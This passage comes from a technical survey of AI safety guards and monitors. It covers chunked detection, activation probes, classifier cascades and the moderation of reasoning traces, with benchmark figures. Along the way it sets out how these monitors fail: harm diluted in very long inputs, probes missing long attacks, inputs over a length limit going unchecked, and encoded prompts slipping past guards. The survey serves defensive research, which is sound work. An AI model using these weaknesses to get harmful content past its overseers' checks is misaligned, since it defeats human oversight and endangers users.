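A rough calculation shows how much this may matter. With pieces of 256 words, the false positive rate was 14.2% on inputs that fit into one piece and 45.4% on inputs of 128 pieces. If the 127 additional pieces caused all of the increase, and their errors were independent, each had a false positive rate of about 0.36%. If each had a rate of 1%, the rate on the 128-piece inputs would have been 76%. The rate per piece on unfiltered text is unknown, but an operator can measure it by running the guard on pieces of its own harmless documents.

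Chen and colleagues also tested splitting on real conversations, source code and Chinese Wikipedia. They describe no filtering of these sources, so these tests come closer to unfiltered text. Splitting still raised average F1, from 47.0 to 71.0 with conversations, from 67.9 to 80.0 with code and from 57.4 to 74.1 with Chinese text. They give no false positive rates for these tests, but half of the items are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score 66.7. The score for conversations is only about four points higher, which suggests that many of the harmless inputs were flagged. Some of those flags may have been correct, because real conversations can themselves contain harmful requests.

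The routing table's settings maximise F1 on a benchmark in which 58% of the items are unsafe, which understates how much false positives matter when most documents are safe. An operator who sees a few harmful documents per thousand should choose the settings again with realistic weights, which would probably favour larger pieces or no splitting.

### Overlapping pieces

Cutting at fixed points can also split a harmful passage between two pieces, so that neither contains enough of it to be detected. *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes overlapping windows to prevent this. If each window starts half a window after the previous one, any passage up to half a window long appears whole in at least one of them. With 4,096-token windows, a 10,000-token input takes about four passes. The extra passes add delay, so the developers recommend the method mainly for checks that run in the background after the system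 has answered.

They report no detection results for it. Their guard was trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so a 4,096-token window could bring back some of the loss that splitting is meant to avoid. Shorter windows would be safer for recall but would create more chances for a false positive. No form of splitting reliably catches harm spread over several distant pieces, each harmless by itself.

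### Sharpening attention

Attention-head sharpening changes how the guard processes the input without splitting it. Unlike the experiment that multiplied certain heads' attention to the harmful item, it doesn't require knowing where that item is, because it increases the differences in attention these heads already show.

The method divides a head's scores by a temperature *τ* between 0 and 1 before the head converts them into attention weights. In the earlier example, a token with a score advantage of 5 got only 0.45% of the attention among 32,768 tokens. A temperature of 0.5 doubles its advantage to 10, which raises its share to 40%. Real inputs also contain harmless tokens with high scores, and the division increases their advantage too.

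Chen and colleagues applied this sharpening to the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe item over the filler. From 1,024 words upwards, sharpening 10% of heads at a temperature of 0.5 usually worked best. With routing by length, sharpening raised the five-test average by about 13 points, a little over half the gain from splitting. The gap between the two methods is largest on very long inputs. At 32,768 words, the best sharpening setting raised average F1 from 40.2 to 56.2, while splitting with the best piece size raised it to 78.1.

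Sharpening had a false positive rate of 21.9% on the LongGuard items, compared with 29.4% for splitting. It also needed only 1.5 to 1.8 times the original number of tokens. On the two sets of padded reasoning-model outputs, its false positive rate fell below that of the unmodified guards, perhaps because the second pass replaced some unreadable outputs. But the operator needs access to the guard's internal calculations, so the method works only with open models.

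### Reading the protected model's internal states

Both methods still run a separate guard over the text. Activation probes, the kind of classifier that Fomin tested, can avoid this by using the internal states of the protected model. That model already computes these states for every token, so the only extra computation is running a small classifier on them.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from legitimate security work. The probes read the states of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a layer halfway through the model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model for a verdict. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini products.

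The researchers trained most of their probes on only 3,175 examples, none of them long. For the long tests, they placed requests before, after or between whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, over twenty times the length of the longest inputs in LongGuard.

A probe has to turn hundreds of thousands of token states into one score, and the way it does so largely determines how well it handles long inputs. Let *s*ⱼ be the score that the probe gives to token *j*, and let *a*ⱼ be a positive weight that says how relevant the token is. In the more complex probes, a small neural network first converts each token's state into a vector *y*ⱼ. Then *s*ⱼ = *v* · *y*ⱼ and *a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ), where the probe learns *v* and *q* in training. For an input of *n* tokens, the four main designs are:

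- **Mean:** (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*
- **Attention:** (*a*₁*s*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ)
- **Maximum:** the largest *s*ⱼ
- **Rolling window:** the attention formula applied to every run of ten consecutive tokens, keeping the largest result

The last three designs can have several heads, each with its own *v* and, where needed, *q*. The probe adds up their results.

### A 50-token request in 900,000 tokens

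Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags inputs with a total above 0. The request is 50 tokens long, and the input containing it is 900,000 tokens long. For the attention designs, suppose also that *q* · *y*ⱼ is 5 higher for the request's tokens, so each of them gets about 148 times the weight of any other token.

| Design | Request alone | Request in 900,000 tokens |
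|---|---|---|
| Mean | +10 | −0.999 |
| Attention | +10 | −0.91 |
| Maximum | +10 | +10 |
| Rolling window | +10 | +10 |

The mean is (50 × 10 − 899,950) / 900,000, so the request has almost no effect on it. Each token in the request would have to score about 18,000 to bring the total above zero. The attention design does only slightly better. Even if each of the 50 tokens has 148 times the weight of any other token, together they receive 0.8% of the total weight because there are so many others. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same weights would give them 89% and a score of +8.7. The guard models' own attention is diluted in the same way.

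Taking the maximum token score solves the problem, but as with chunked detection, longer inputs are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Here, an error on a single token is enough. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above zero, and these errors were independent, the probe would flag 59% of harmless inputs of this length.

The rolling window requires several neighbouring tokens to have high scores. A single harmless token with a score of +5 would trigger the maximum probe, but in an equally weighted window with nine other tokens at −1, the average would be −0.4, which would not trigger a flag. Ronchetti's change to kNNGuard, which averaged the two highest of many readings, is a similar compromise.

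### What the Gemini probes missed

The measured results closely match the example. The table's first two columns show miss rates on attacks, and the third shows the false positive rate on long harmless prompts. The three Gemini models received a written moderation prompt and answered it directly.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
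| Mean probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

The mean and attention probes look acceptable on short attacks but miss nearly all long ones. Their false positive rates on long prompts are low only because they flag almost nothing of that length. The maximum probe flags too many long prompts, and a version with twenty heads flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

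Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further work. Its 1.2% false positive rate is very low for inputs this long. A guard that checked 900,000 tokens in 900 pieces would need a false positive rate of about 0.0014% per piece to match it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probe looks only for cyberattacks, while a guard with a broad policy can make more kinds of mistakes, and because all of the harmless long prompts were about code.

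The probe's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash on long attacks is less certain. The published percentages imply that the probe missed 7 of 231 long attacks and Flash missed 14. The comparison also depends on the probe's threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set on short prompts by minimising a weighted error that counted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. When they raised that weight to fifty, the same probe missed 10% of the long attacks and flagged only 0.4% of the harmless long prompts. Flash gives a verdict without a threshold, so its results stayed the same.

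Inputs can also differ from the training data in ways other than length. On conversations that turn harmful over several messages, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks and Flash missed 14%. On attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Across all the tests, the probe's weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash.

### Training on long inputs

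Instead of improving the formula, developers can train the probe on long examples. In the table, this reduced the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, so the design can handle long inputs if it is trained on them. But training cost 22 times as much. The stored states of prompts with up to a million tokens don't fit into the memory of the chips used for training, so the researchers had to build a system to move them in and out.

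A company that trains one final probe may accept a one-time cost of this size, but the cost is a bigger obstacle during development. Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 different random starting points, and their automated search tried about 2,500 designs. The search started with the attention probe and independently arrived at designs based on the maximum. Its best design missed 4.8% of the long attacks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless long prompts. The search scored designs partly on long examples, so this result is weaker evidence that training on short text is enough.

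### Cascades

Probes take little enough compute to run on every input, while large models are better at several kinds of difficult input. A cascade combines them by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the large model.

Kramár and colleagues combined a rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. Its error was lowest when Flash judged about 8% of inputs, although an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and it could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and the researchers chose the best points on the same test data they used to report results, which makes the advantage look somewhat larger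 than it would be in use.

A cascade can correct a first-stage error only if the first stage sends that input to the large model. The mean probe gives nearly all very long inputs the same low score, so a threshold low enough to catch the long attacks would send almost all long inputs to the large model. Kramár and colleagues don't report the cascade's miss rate on long attacks separately, and Flash itself missed 6% of them.

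Anthropic uses a similar cascade to protect Claude against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a small language model as the first stage. It used about a third as much compute per input as the second-stage classifier and passed on 10% of traffic, but because it ran on all traffic, it accounted for 77% of the system's total compute. Replacing it with a probe removed most of the first stage's compute.

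In a month-long trial on real traffic that did not affect users, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined both scores and would have refused 0.05% of queries. That is fewer than one in a hundred of the cases the probe passed on, so the first stage can produce many false positives without causing many refusals. The whole system used about 40 times less computing power than running an earlier classifier on every exchange.

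Combining the scores also improved detection, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on recorded attacks, they cut the conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about inputs of several hundred thousand tokens.

A second stage could also reduce the false positives of chunked detection. At a false positive rate of 1% per piece, a harmless document of 128 pieces has 1.3 flagged pieces on average. If a stronger guard rechecked only those pieces and wrongly upheld one flag in twenty, the combined rate would be 0.05% per piece. With independent errors, the system would then flag 6% of harmless documents instead of 72%. This would take little extra computation, but the stronger guard would have to uphold nearly all of the correct flags.

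### Length limits of commercial services

Operators who use a commercial moderation service often have to split long inputs. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation describes a service that checks user prompts and attached documents for attempts to manipulate a model. The service accepts at most 10,000 characters of prompt and 10,000 characters of documents per call, and returns an error if either is longer. The application then has to decide whether to split, shorten or refuse the text. If a developer handles the error by letting the request through, inputs over the limit go unchecked.

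Microsoft's page dates from 2024, but software that connects to the service still used the same limit in mid-2026. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that splits longer text into pieces of at most 10,000 characters without dropping any of it. The gateway checks the pieces one after another, with no cap on their number and no overall time limit, so the delay grows with the length of the input. By default, it blocks the request if a check fails or takes too long.

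A 32,768-word document has roughly 200,000 characters, so checking it takes 20 calls. If each took a fifth of a second, the user would wait four seconds before the model started to answer. A prompt of 900,000 tokens would need about 360 calls and more than a minute. Splitting hardly changes the price, since Microsoft charges per 1,000 characters, rounded up, as LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* explains.

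Pieces of 10,000 characters contain about 1,600 words, many more than the 128 or 256 that worked best in LongGuard. Some open guards lost half their recall at 1,024 words. Microsoft's service may be more robust, and an operator can test this by sending the same harmful passage once by itself and once inside a full-length piece.

OpenAI's current moderation model accepts text and images, with a limit of 20 megabytes per image file. OpenAI's page for its older text-only model lists 32,768 tokens as the maximum output, so operators can't use that number to determine how long a document the model can check.

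## Why reasoning traces are harder to judge than answers

Reasoning models also produce long text, in the traces they write before they answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model refuses, but its trace has already set out ways to do it. A guard model that reads only the answer misses this. If it reads the trace, it has to give a single verdict on text that contains both harmful detail and a reluctance to help.

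### How a trace differs from an answer

The most obvious difference is that traces are longer. *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared unsafe traces with unsafe answers from two common test sets. Almost all the answers in one set were under 250 tokens, and most in the other were under 500. Many traces ran past 500 tokens and some past 3,000, so a harmful passage can be diluted, as in a long document.

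An answer usually keeps to one position, while a reasoning trace may begin with a warning, work through a harmful method and end with a decision to refuse. Words such as "wait", "however" and "instead" are much more frequent in traces than in answers. Developers also reward reasoning models mainly for their final answers, so training does less to make the traces safe.

The trace still influences the answer. For a question *Q*, the probability of a particular answer is

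P(answer | *Q*) = Σ P(answer | trace, *Q*) × P(trace | *Q*),

where the sum runs over every trace the model might write. A trace that works out a harmful method makes a harmful answer more likely, but the model can still refuse at the end.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) gave jailbreak prompts to four open reasoning models and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The table shows how often each combination of trace and answer occurred.

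| Model | Both safe | Only answer unsafe | Only trace unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 0% | 1% | 12% | 87% |
| OpenThinker 32B | 0% | 1% | 6% | 93% |
| QwQ 32B | 3% | 5% | 8% | 84% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 11% | 8% | 17% | 63% |

Most unsafe traces led to unsafe answers, but most of the safe answers followed an unsafe trace. A perfect guard that checked only the answers would miss between 6% and 21% of the unsafe traces, depending on the model. One that checked only the traces would miss between 1% and 12% of the unsafe answers.

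The shares of safe answers match the refusal rates that Zhao and colleagues report for the same models, so they seem to have counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as unsafe. This may exaggerate the harm.

Safe traces with unsafe answers can be much more common in models that reason about images. *Think in Safety* (2025) found this combination in 46.6% of cases for the model QVQ-Preview, partly because the trace sometimes barely engaged with the harmful request.

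### 800 answers and 800 traces

To test existing guards on traces, Li and colleagues gave questions from four safety datasets to four commercial reasoning models and collected 800 answers and 800 traces, about half of them unsafe. Three experts labelled each item, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.72) was higher than the agreement on WildGuard's test set. The table shows each guard's F1 on answers and on traces for three of the four models.

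| Guard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 36.4 → 13.0 | 37.0 → 15.9 | 42.1 → 6.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 41.9 → 11.3 | 39.0 → 37.3 | 48.5 → 36.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29.5 → 13.1 | 29.7 → 29.5 | 56.9 → 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3 → 23.0 | 34.9 → 18.9 | 44.7 → 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 → 21.4 | 65.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 53.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3 → 3.5 | 43.6 → 37.1 | 57.9 → 52.3 |

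Every guard did worse on traces than on answers in every comparison, by 0.2 to 35.2 points and 16 on average. The guards were also weak on answers, where no F1 score exceeded 68. Either the questions were unusually hard or the experts applied a broader policy than the guards did.

Length doesn't explain the largest losses. Guards lost an average of 24 points on Claude's traces, compared with 10 on Gemini's and 16 on Grok's, yet Claude's traces had a median length of only 182 tokens. The guards caught between 4% and 36% of the unsafe Claude traces that were at most 128 tokens long. Li and colleagues found that Claude often presented the material as medical or workplace-safety education while still including information that someone could misuse. The experts labelled such traces unsafe, but a guard with a narrower policy could reasonably classify them as safe.

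### Three levels of harm

The same team then built ReasoningShield, a guard trained on traces. It covers ten risk categories and gives each trace one of three levels:

- **Safe (0):** the trace answers a harmless question, refuses a harmful one, or contains nothing that would help someone cause harm.
- **Potentially harmful (0.5):** it gives partial or conceptual information about a harmful method, but not the details needed to carry it out.
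- **Harmful (1):** it contains specific instructions or practical guidance.

Under the guard's instructions, a trace that reveals harmful detail is not safe, even if the model recognised the danger or refused. Both upper levels count as unsafe in the main results.

The training set has 7,000 question-trace pairs, with traces from four open reasoning models. Three general models (Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B) labelled each pair after going through the trace sentence by sentence. Their majority vote agreed with the experts on 92% of the 1,600 items from the earlier test.

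In the first stage of training, the guard learned to reproduce the written analysis and verdict for the 4,358 traces on which all three models agreed. In the second, it learned to prefer analyses of the 2,642 disputed traces that reached the final label over ones that didn't. Adding the second stage raised the 1-billion-parameter version's F1 on traces from 76.8 to 86.3.

Human experts labelled the 2,200 items in the test set. The items come from eight models, four of which are commercial and were not used to create the training data.

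| Guard | F1, open-model traces | F1, commercial traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56.2 | 33.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| MD-Judge 7B | 80.1 | 66.0 |
| ReasoningShield 1B | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| ReasoningShield 3B | 91.8 | 81.4 |

A comparison with GuardReasoner is the best evidence that ReasoningShield's better results come from its trace data. The 3-billion-parameter versions of both guards start from the same Llama model and use similar training methods, but GuardReasoner was trained on prompts and answers. It averaged 80.0 on the test's traces, while ReasoningShield averaged 89.6.

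ReasoningShield's performance transfers only partly to traces from new models. It dropped 10 points on traces from commercial models, and its F1 was just 64.6 on those that answered questions from the BeaverTails dataset. If the commercial models wrote fewer unsafe traces, that lower prevalence may explain some of the drop.

The larger version correctly classified 98.9% of harmful traces, 81.7% of potentially harmful ones and 89.6% of safe ones, so it wrongly flagged about 10% of safe traces. At that rate, if one trace in a hundred were unsafe, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct, even if the model caught every unsafe trace. The false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because most of the safe traces in the test respond to questions from safety benchmarks.

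### How far a better prompt goes

Li and colleagues also tested four general models with two prompts. The first, the standard Llama Guard 3 prompt, is used to check whether the assistant's message violates any of 14 categories. The second, ReasoningShield's own prompt, contains definitions of the three levels, a warning that harmful detail can precede a refusal, and an instruction to analyze each sentence. The table shows F1 on commercial traces.

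| Model | Llama Guard prompt | ReasoningShield prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74.0 | 82.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.7 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4 | 51.3 |

The prompt alone raised GPT-4o's score by almost 15 points. Qwen2.5 reached 82.5, slightly above the trained guard's 81.4. Much of the difficulty with traces therefore seems to come from what the model is told to look for. ReasoningShield's advantage is its size, since with a small fraction of the parameters it roughly matches the best of the three models that labelled its training data. Gemma lost 23 points with the same prompt, so an operator can't assume that instructions written for one model will suit another.

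Besides defining harm, the prompt includes guidance on how to evaluate traces and instructions for step-by-step analysis. Removing the guidance lowered Qwen2.5's F1 from 88.0 to 83.0, while removing the step-by-step instructions lowered it to 72.3.

### Judging a trace in pieces

Chunked detection also recovers much of the loss. Li and colleagues split 200 traces into windows of 100 tokens and ran two existing guards on them. Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 50.7 to 76.7 and WildGuard's from 63.9 to 85.3. ReasoningShield reached 92.5 on whole traces.

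They don't report how many safe traces this method flagged. False positives add up across windows, as they do with documents, and a window may contain a dangerous idea but not the sentence that rejects it.

The ReasoningShield paper argues that its model also needs less computing time than splitting a trace into windows, but that depends on which guard checks the windows. ReasoningShield writes an analysis before its verdict and took 5.8 seconds per item in the paper's timing test, compared with 1.5 for WildGuard and 0.18 for Llama Guard 3. At those speeds, WildGuard would take about 15 seconds to check a 1,000-token trace in ten windows, while Llama Guard 3 would take less than two.

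### TRACE: 18 guards on prompts, traces and answers

TRACE, the benchmark with the mace example, allows a broader comparison. It has 5,000 items in English and Chinese, each with a prompt, a trace and an answer. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a dataset that covers nine risk categories and ten kinds of attack, and the safe prompts come from real chatbot conversations. Wu and colleagues generated the traces and answers with Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and a version of each edited to suppress refusals.

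The table shows F1 for nine of the 18 guards. Each guard received either the prompt alone, the prompt with the trace, or the prompt with the answer.

| Guard | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Octopus 14B | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
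| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

On average, guards scored 9 points lower on traces than on prompts. Part of this gap comes from the share of unsafe examples, which is about 57% for prompts, 46% for traces and 45% for answers. A guard that flagged everything would score about 73 on prompts, 63 on traces and 62 on answers. Guards also scored 4 points lower on traces than on answers. This is better evidence that traces are harder, because the unsafe shares are almost equal. Many guards are weak on traces, where the average score of 66.3 is only three points better than flagging everything.

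Even the best guard on traces, YuFeng-XGuard, missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of safe ones. Its F1 was only 38.9 on traces produced from prompts that attackers had encoded to hide their wording.

### Why the gap is smaller in TRACE

Guards lost 16 points between answers and traces in the ReasoningShield test but only 4 in TRACE. Newer guards explain little of this difference, because the five guards in both tests (the four main Llama Guards and WildGuard) also lost less in TRACE, an average of 7 points compared with 18. The ten other TRACE guards released in 2025 or 2026 lost about 5. The best of them lost only 2, but the three sizes of Qwen3Guard lost between 8 and 11, even though their training data included outputs from reasoning models.

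Most of the difference must therefore come from the tests. The traces in TRACE come from small models, two of which rarely refuse. When such a model complies with a harmful request, its trace and its answer are both likely to be openly harmful, so one is unlikely to be much harder to judge than the other. The commercial models in the other test were more likely to present harmful information in cautious or educational language.

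Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning made the smallest model and the 235-billion-parameter model less safe, but it made mid-sized models safer.

TRACE may also contain too few long traces. Wu and colleagues capped outputs at 6,000 tokens and removed those without a trace or an answer, which would have excluded any trace still unfinished at the cap. Four models and 1,993 prompts should give 7,972 outputs, but only 5,000 remained after the removal.

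The labels also differ, because human experts applied written criteria for traces in the ReasoningShield test, while three language models voted in TRACE. People relabelled a TRACE item if no model on the winning side had supplied a valid quotation. TRACE's labelling instructions define the risk categories but give no criterion for an unsafe trace. The models also saw the prompt, trace and answer together, so a refusal in the answer may have made the trace look safer. That would make the trace and answer labels more alike and shrink the gap. When people relabelled 1,000 items, they agreed closely with the models (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84), but they also saw all three parts at once.

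### Pointing to the harmful passage

A reviewer who receives a flagged trace of 3,000 tokens needs to know where the problem is. Wu and colleagues tested this with four guards from three families that explain their verdicts. They compared the words in each explanation with the passages that the labelling models had quoted, using

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the explanation + words in the quoted evidence).

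The best guard scored 14.9% on traces, 13.7% on answers and 11.7% on prompts. The paper concludes that guards have difficulty identifying the evidence for their own verdicts.

This measure is very strict because the guards wrote explanations in their own words instead of quoting. A 100-word explanation that contained an entire 10-word passage would score only 18%, and a correct paraphrase could score close to zero. But some explanations were clearly wrong. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard treated a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice.

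Li and colleagues used a more lenient test. People read ReasoningShield's analyses of 120 unsafe traces and checked whether each analysis identified at least one passage that supported the label. ReasoningShield did this for 89.2% of the traces, compared with 54.2% for the Llama model it was built from. On 80 safe traces, it never identified a nonexistent harm. A guard with a false positive rate of 10% would be expected to do so about eight times, so these safe traces were probably easier than the ones in the main test.

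### What each sentence contributes

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies each of the 56,931 sentences in 1,018 reasoning traces by its role. The traces come from ReasoningShield's training data, and all were labelled harmful or potentially harmful. Ten of the 16 roles are harmful, such as overriding an impulse to refuse, supplying technical knowledge or helping to avoid detection. Three preserve safety, such as acknowledging a risk, and three are neutral.

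Eight people labelled 691 sentences in two groups, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset for about $22. The most common role was supplying harmful knowledge, at 39% of sentences, but even in these traces, 31% were neutral or preserved safety.

The role of a sentence can depend on what follows it. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as an empty disclaimer if the model goes on to help. A guard that checks a trace while the model is still writing it doesn't yet have the text it needs to distinguish the two cases.

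Harmful content also often appears in a trace without warning. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, none of the five sentences before it contained a safety concern or an excuse for what followed.

Existing methods could separate harmful sentences from the rest but were much worse at naming their roles. Activation probes had a macro-F1 of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 at separating harmful sentences and 0.25 to 0.50 at naming the 16 roles. The best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a few examples in its prompt, reached 0.56 on the roles, and a small Llama model that Kakkar and colleagues trained on the data reached 0.64.

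These scores probably understate what a guard could do. Claude saw the whole trace when it assigned the labels, but the classifiers judged each sentence on its own, so they often lacked the context that determines the right label. The dataset also has no traces labelled safe, so it can't show how often a classifier would wrongly flag a model that considers a request carefully and refuses.

### Is it unsafe to consider a harmful method and reject it?

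The three benchmarks treat this case differently.

| Benchmark | What makes a trace unsafe | Effect of a later refusal |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield | Information that could help someone cause harm | None once the trace contains such information |
| TRACE | The labelling models decide | Not specified |
| HarmThoughts | Labels sentences by role, not whole traces | Can change the role of an earlier warning |

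Even ReasoningShield's rule is not entirely clear. Its manual for human annotators describes a potentially harmful trace as one that implies risky content "without clear denial", but the guard's instructions make no exception for denials.

The main argument for ignoring the refusal is that, if the product shows traces to users, someone who wanted the instructions already has them. An unsafe trace is also a strong sign that the answer will be unsafe. In Zhao and colleagues' test, 79% to 94% of unsafe traces led to unsafe answers.

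A model often has to reason about what a request involves before it can identify the danger. A guard that flags every mention of a harmful method will also flag the reasoning behind careful refusals. If the system then replaces the answer with a standard block message, a user who asked about self-harm may not receive a supportive reply.

A broad definition of harm also covers discussion that many policies would allow. Li and colleagues present two such cases as successes for ReasoningShield. The model rated one trace potentially harmful because it discussed the historical and economic causes of prejudice in America, and another harmful because it explained which remarks hurt children most.

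The level of detail in a trace is more useful than its topic for judging whether it is safe to show. A trace that mentions that a bomb requires explosives and then declines to help gives the reader no new information, but one with quantities and assembly steps is dangerous to show to a user even if it ends in the same refusal. ReasoningShield has a middle level that operators can count as safe or harmful, depending on how much detail they want to allow. On WildGuard's test answers, counting that level as safe raised precision from 83.0% to 96.4% but lowered recall from 88.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues don't report this trade-off for traces.

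Benchmarks could make the choice of definition visible by reporting recall separately for unsafe traces that end in a refusal. TRACE labels the trace and the answer separately, so its labels already allow a close approximation, but its published scores combine these cases with traces that led to harmful answers.

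## Checking a reasoning trace while the model is running

An operator who moderates a reasoning model has to choose what to check and when. Checking only the answer takes the least compute. But either the trace or the answer can be harmful when the other is not, so checking only one misses some harm. Checking both gives the guard two chances to flag a harmless exchange by mistake.

When to run the guard depends mainly on whether the user sees the trace as the model writes it. If the trace is hidden, the guard can wait until it is finished and then read all of it, including any refusal at the end, while the operator holds back the start of the answer. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, this check would take about 0.2 seconds with Llama Guard 3 and almost six with ReasoningShield. If the user sees the trace live, the guard must judge it token by token, which also lets the operator stop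 a harmful trace early and save the compute needed to finish it.

### How Qwen3Guard-Stream judges each token

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a second version of Qwen3Guard, built for this purpose. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team attached two small classifiers, called heads, to the final layer of a Qwen3 language model. One classifies the user's prompt and the other the chatbot's output. Both use the guard's internal states, not the chatbot's, so the guard, unlike the Gemini probes, works with any chatbot whose text the operator can read. However, the operator has to run a second model over every token.

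Moderation proceeds in four steps:

1. The operator's software sends the user's prompt to the chatbot and the guard at the same time. The guard labels the prompt, and the software decides whether to continue.
2. The chatbot starts writing, and the software passes each token to the guard immediately.
3. The output head gives each token a label of safe, controversial or unsafe, based on everything up to that point.
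4. If two tokens in a row are controversial or unsafe, the guard flags the output from the second one onwards, and the software can stop it.

The last rule prevents a single wrongly flagged token from stopping the output. If the head wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand and its errors are independent, a single-token rule would stop 95% of harmless 3,000-token traces, while the two-token rule would stop only 0.3%. Neighbouring tokens have similar internal states, so their errors probably occur together, which would make the benefit smaller. False positives still add up over a long trace, as they do in chunked detection.

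*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a similar guard with a single head on a model of 0.8 billion parameters. The previous version generated its label as text, and doing that after every token would have multiplied the computation required.

An operator could also rerun an ordinary guard on the text as it grows. The Qwen team simulated this by resubmitting the whole output so far after every 32 tokens. For a 3,200-token trace, the guard would run 100 times and process about 160,000 tokens, 50 times the length of the trace. Storing the guard's earlier computations would reduce this repeated processing.

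### Accuracy and delay

The streaming version is slightly less accurate than the version that reads finished text. The table compares their F1 scores. The first two columns are averages over seven English test sets, using the better of strict and loose mode for each set. The last two columns give strict-mode scores on one of those sets, which contains hand-labelled outputs from reasoning models.

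| Size | All sets, finished text | All sets, streaming | Reasoning models, finished text | Reasoning models, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.0 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 |
| 4B | 83.7 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| 8B | 83.9 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

The average loss is two or three points. On outputs from reasoning models, the two larger versions lose almost nothing, and the 4-billion-parameter version gains slightly. These scores only measure whether the guard flagged an output at some point, but a streaming guard also has to flag it in time.

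To measure the delay, annotators marked the first sentence in which each output became unsafe or controversial. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence for about 86% of 813 answers. For 569 outputs that included a trace, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) about 66.8% of the time, presumably counting from where the harm began. The measure for traces is more lenient, so the real gap between answers and traces is probably wider than 19 points.

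A user watching the trace live could therefore read 100 words of harmful text before the output stops, or more in a third of cases. Delaying the display by 128 tokens would keep the user from seeing any of that text in the other two thirds. On very long traces, the guard may also show the loss of recall that Chen and colleagues found in Qwen3Guard.

### Flags that come before the refusal

A streaming guard has to judge each part of a trace before the model has written the rest. Suppose the trace about airport security mentions a possible hiding place for the mace and ends with a decision to decline. If the guard stops the model as soon as the hiding place is mentioned, the model never writes the refusal.

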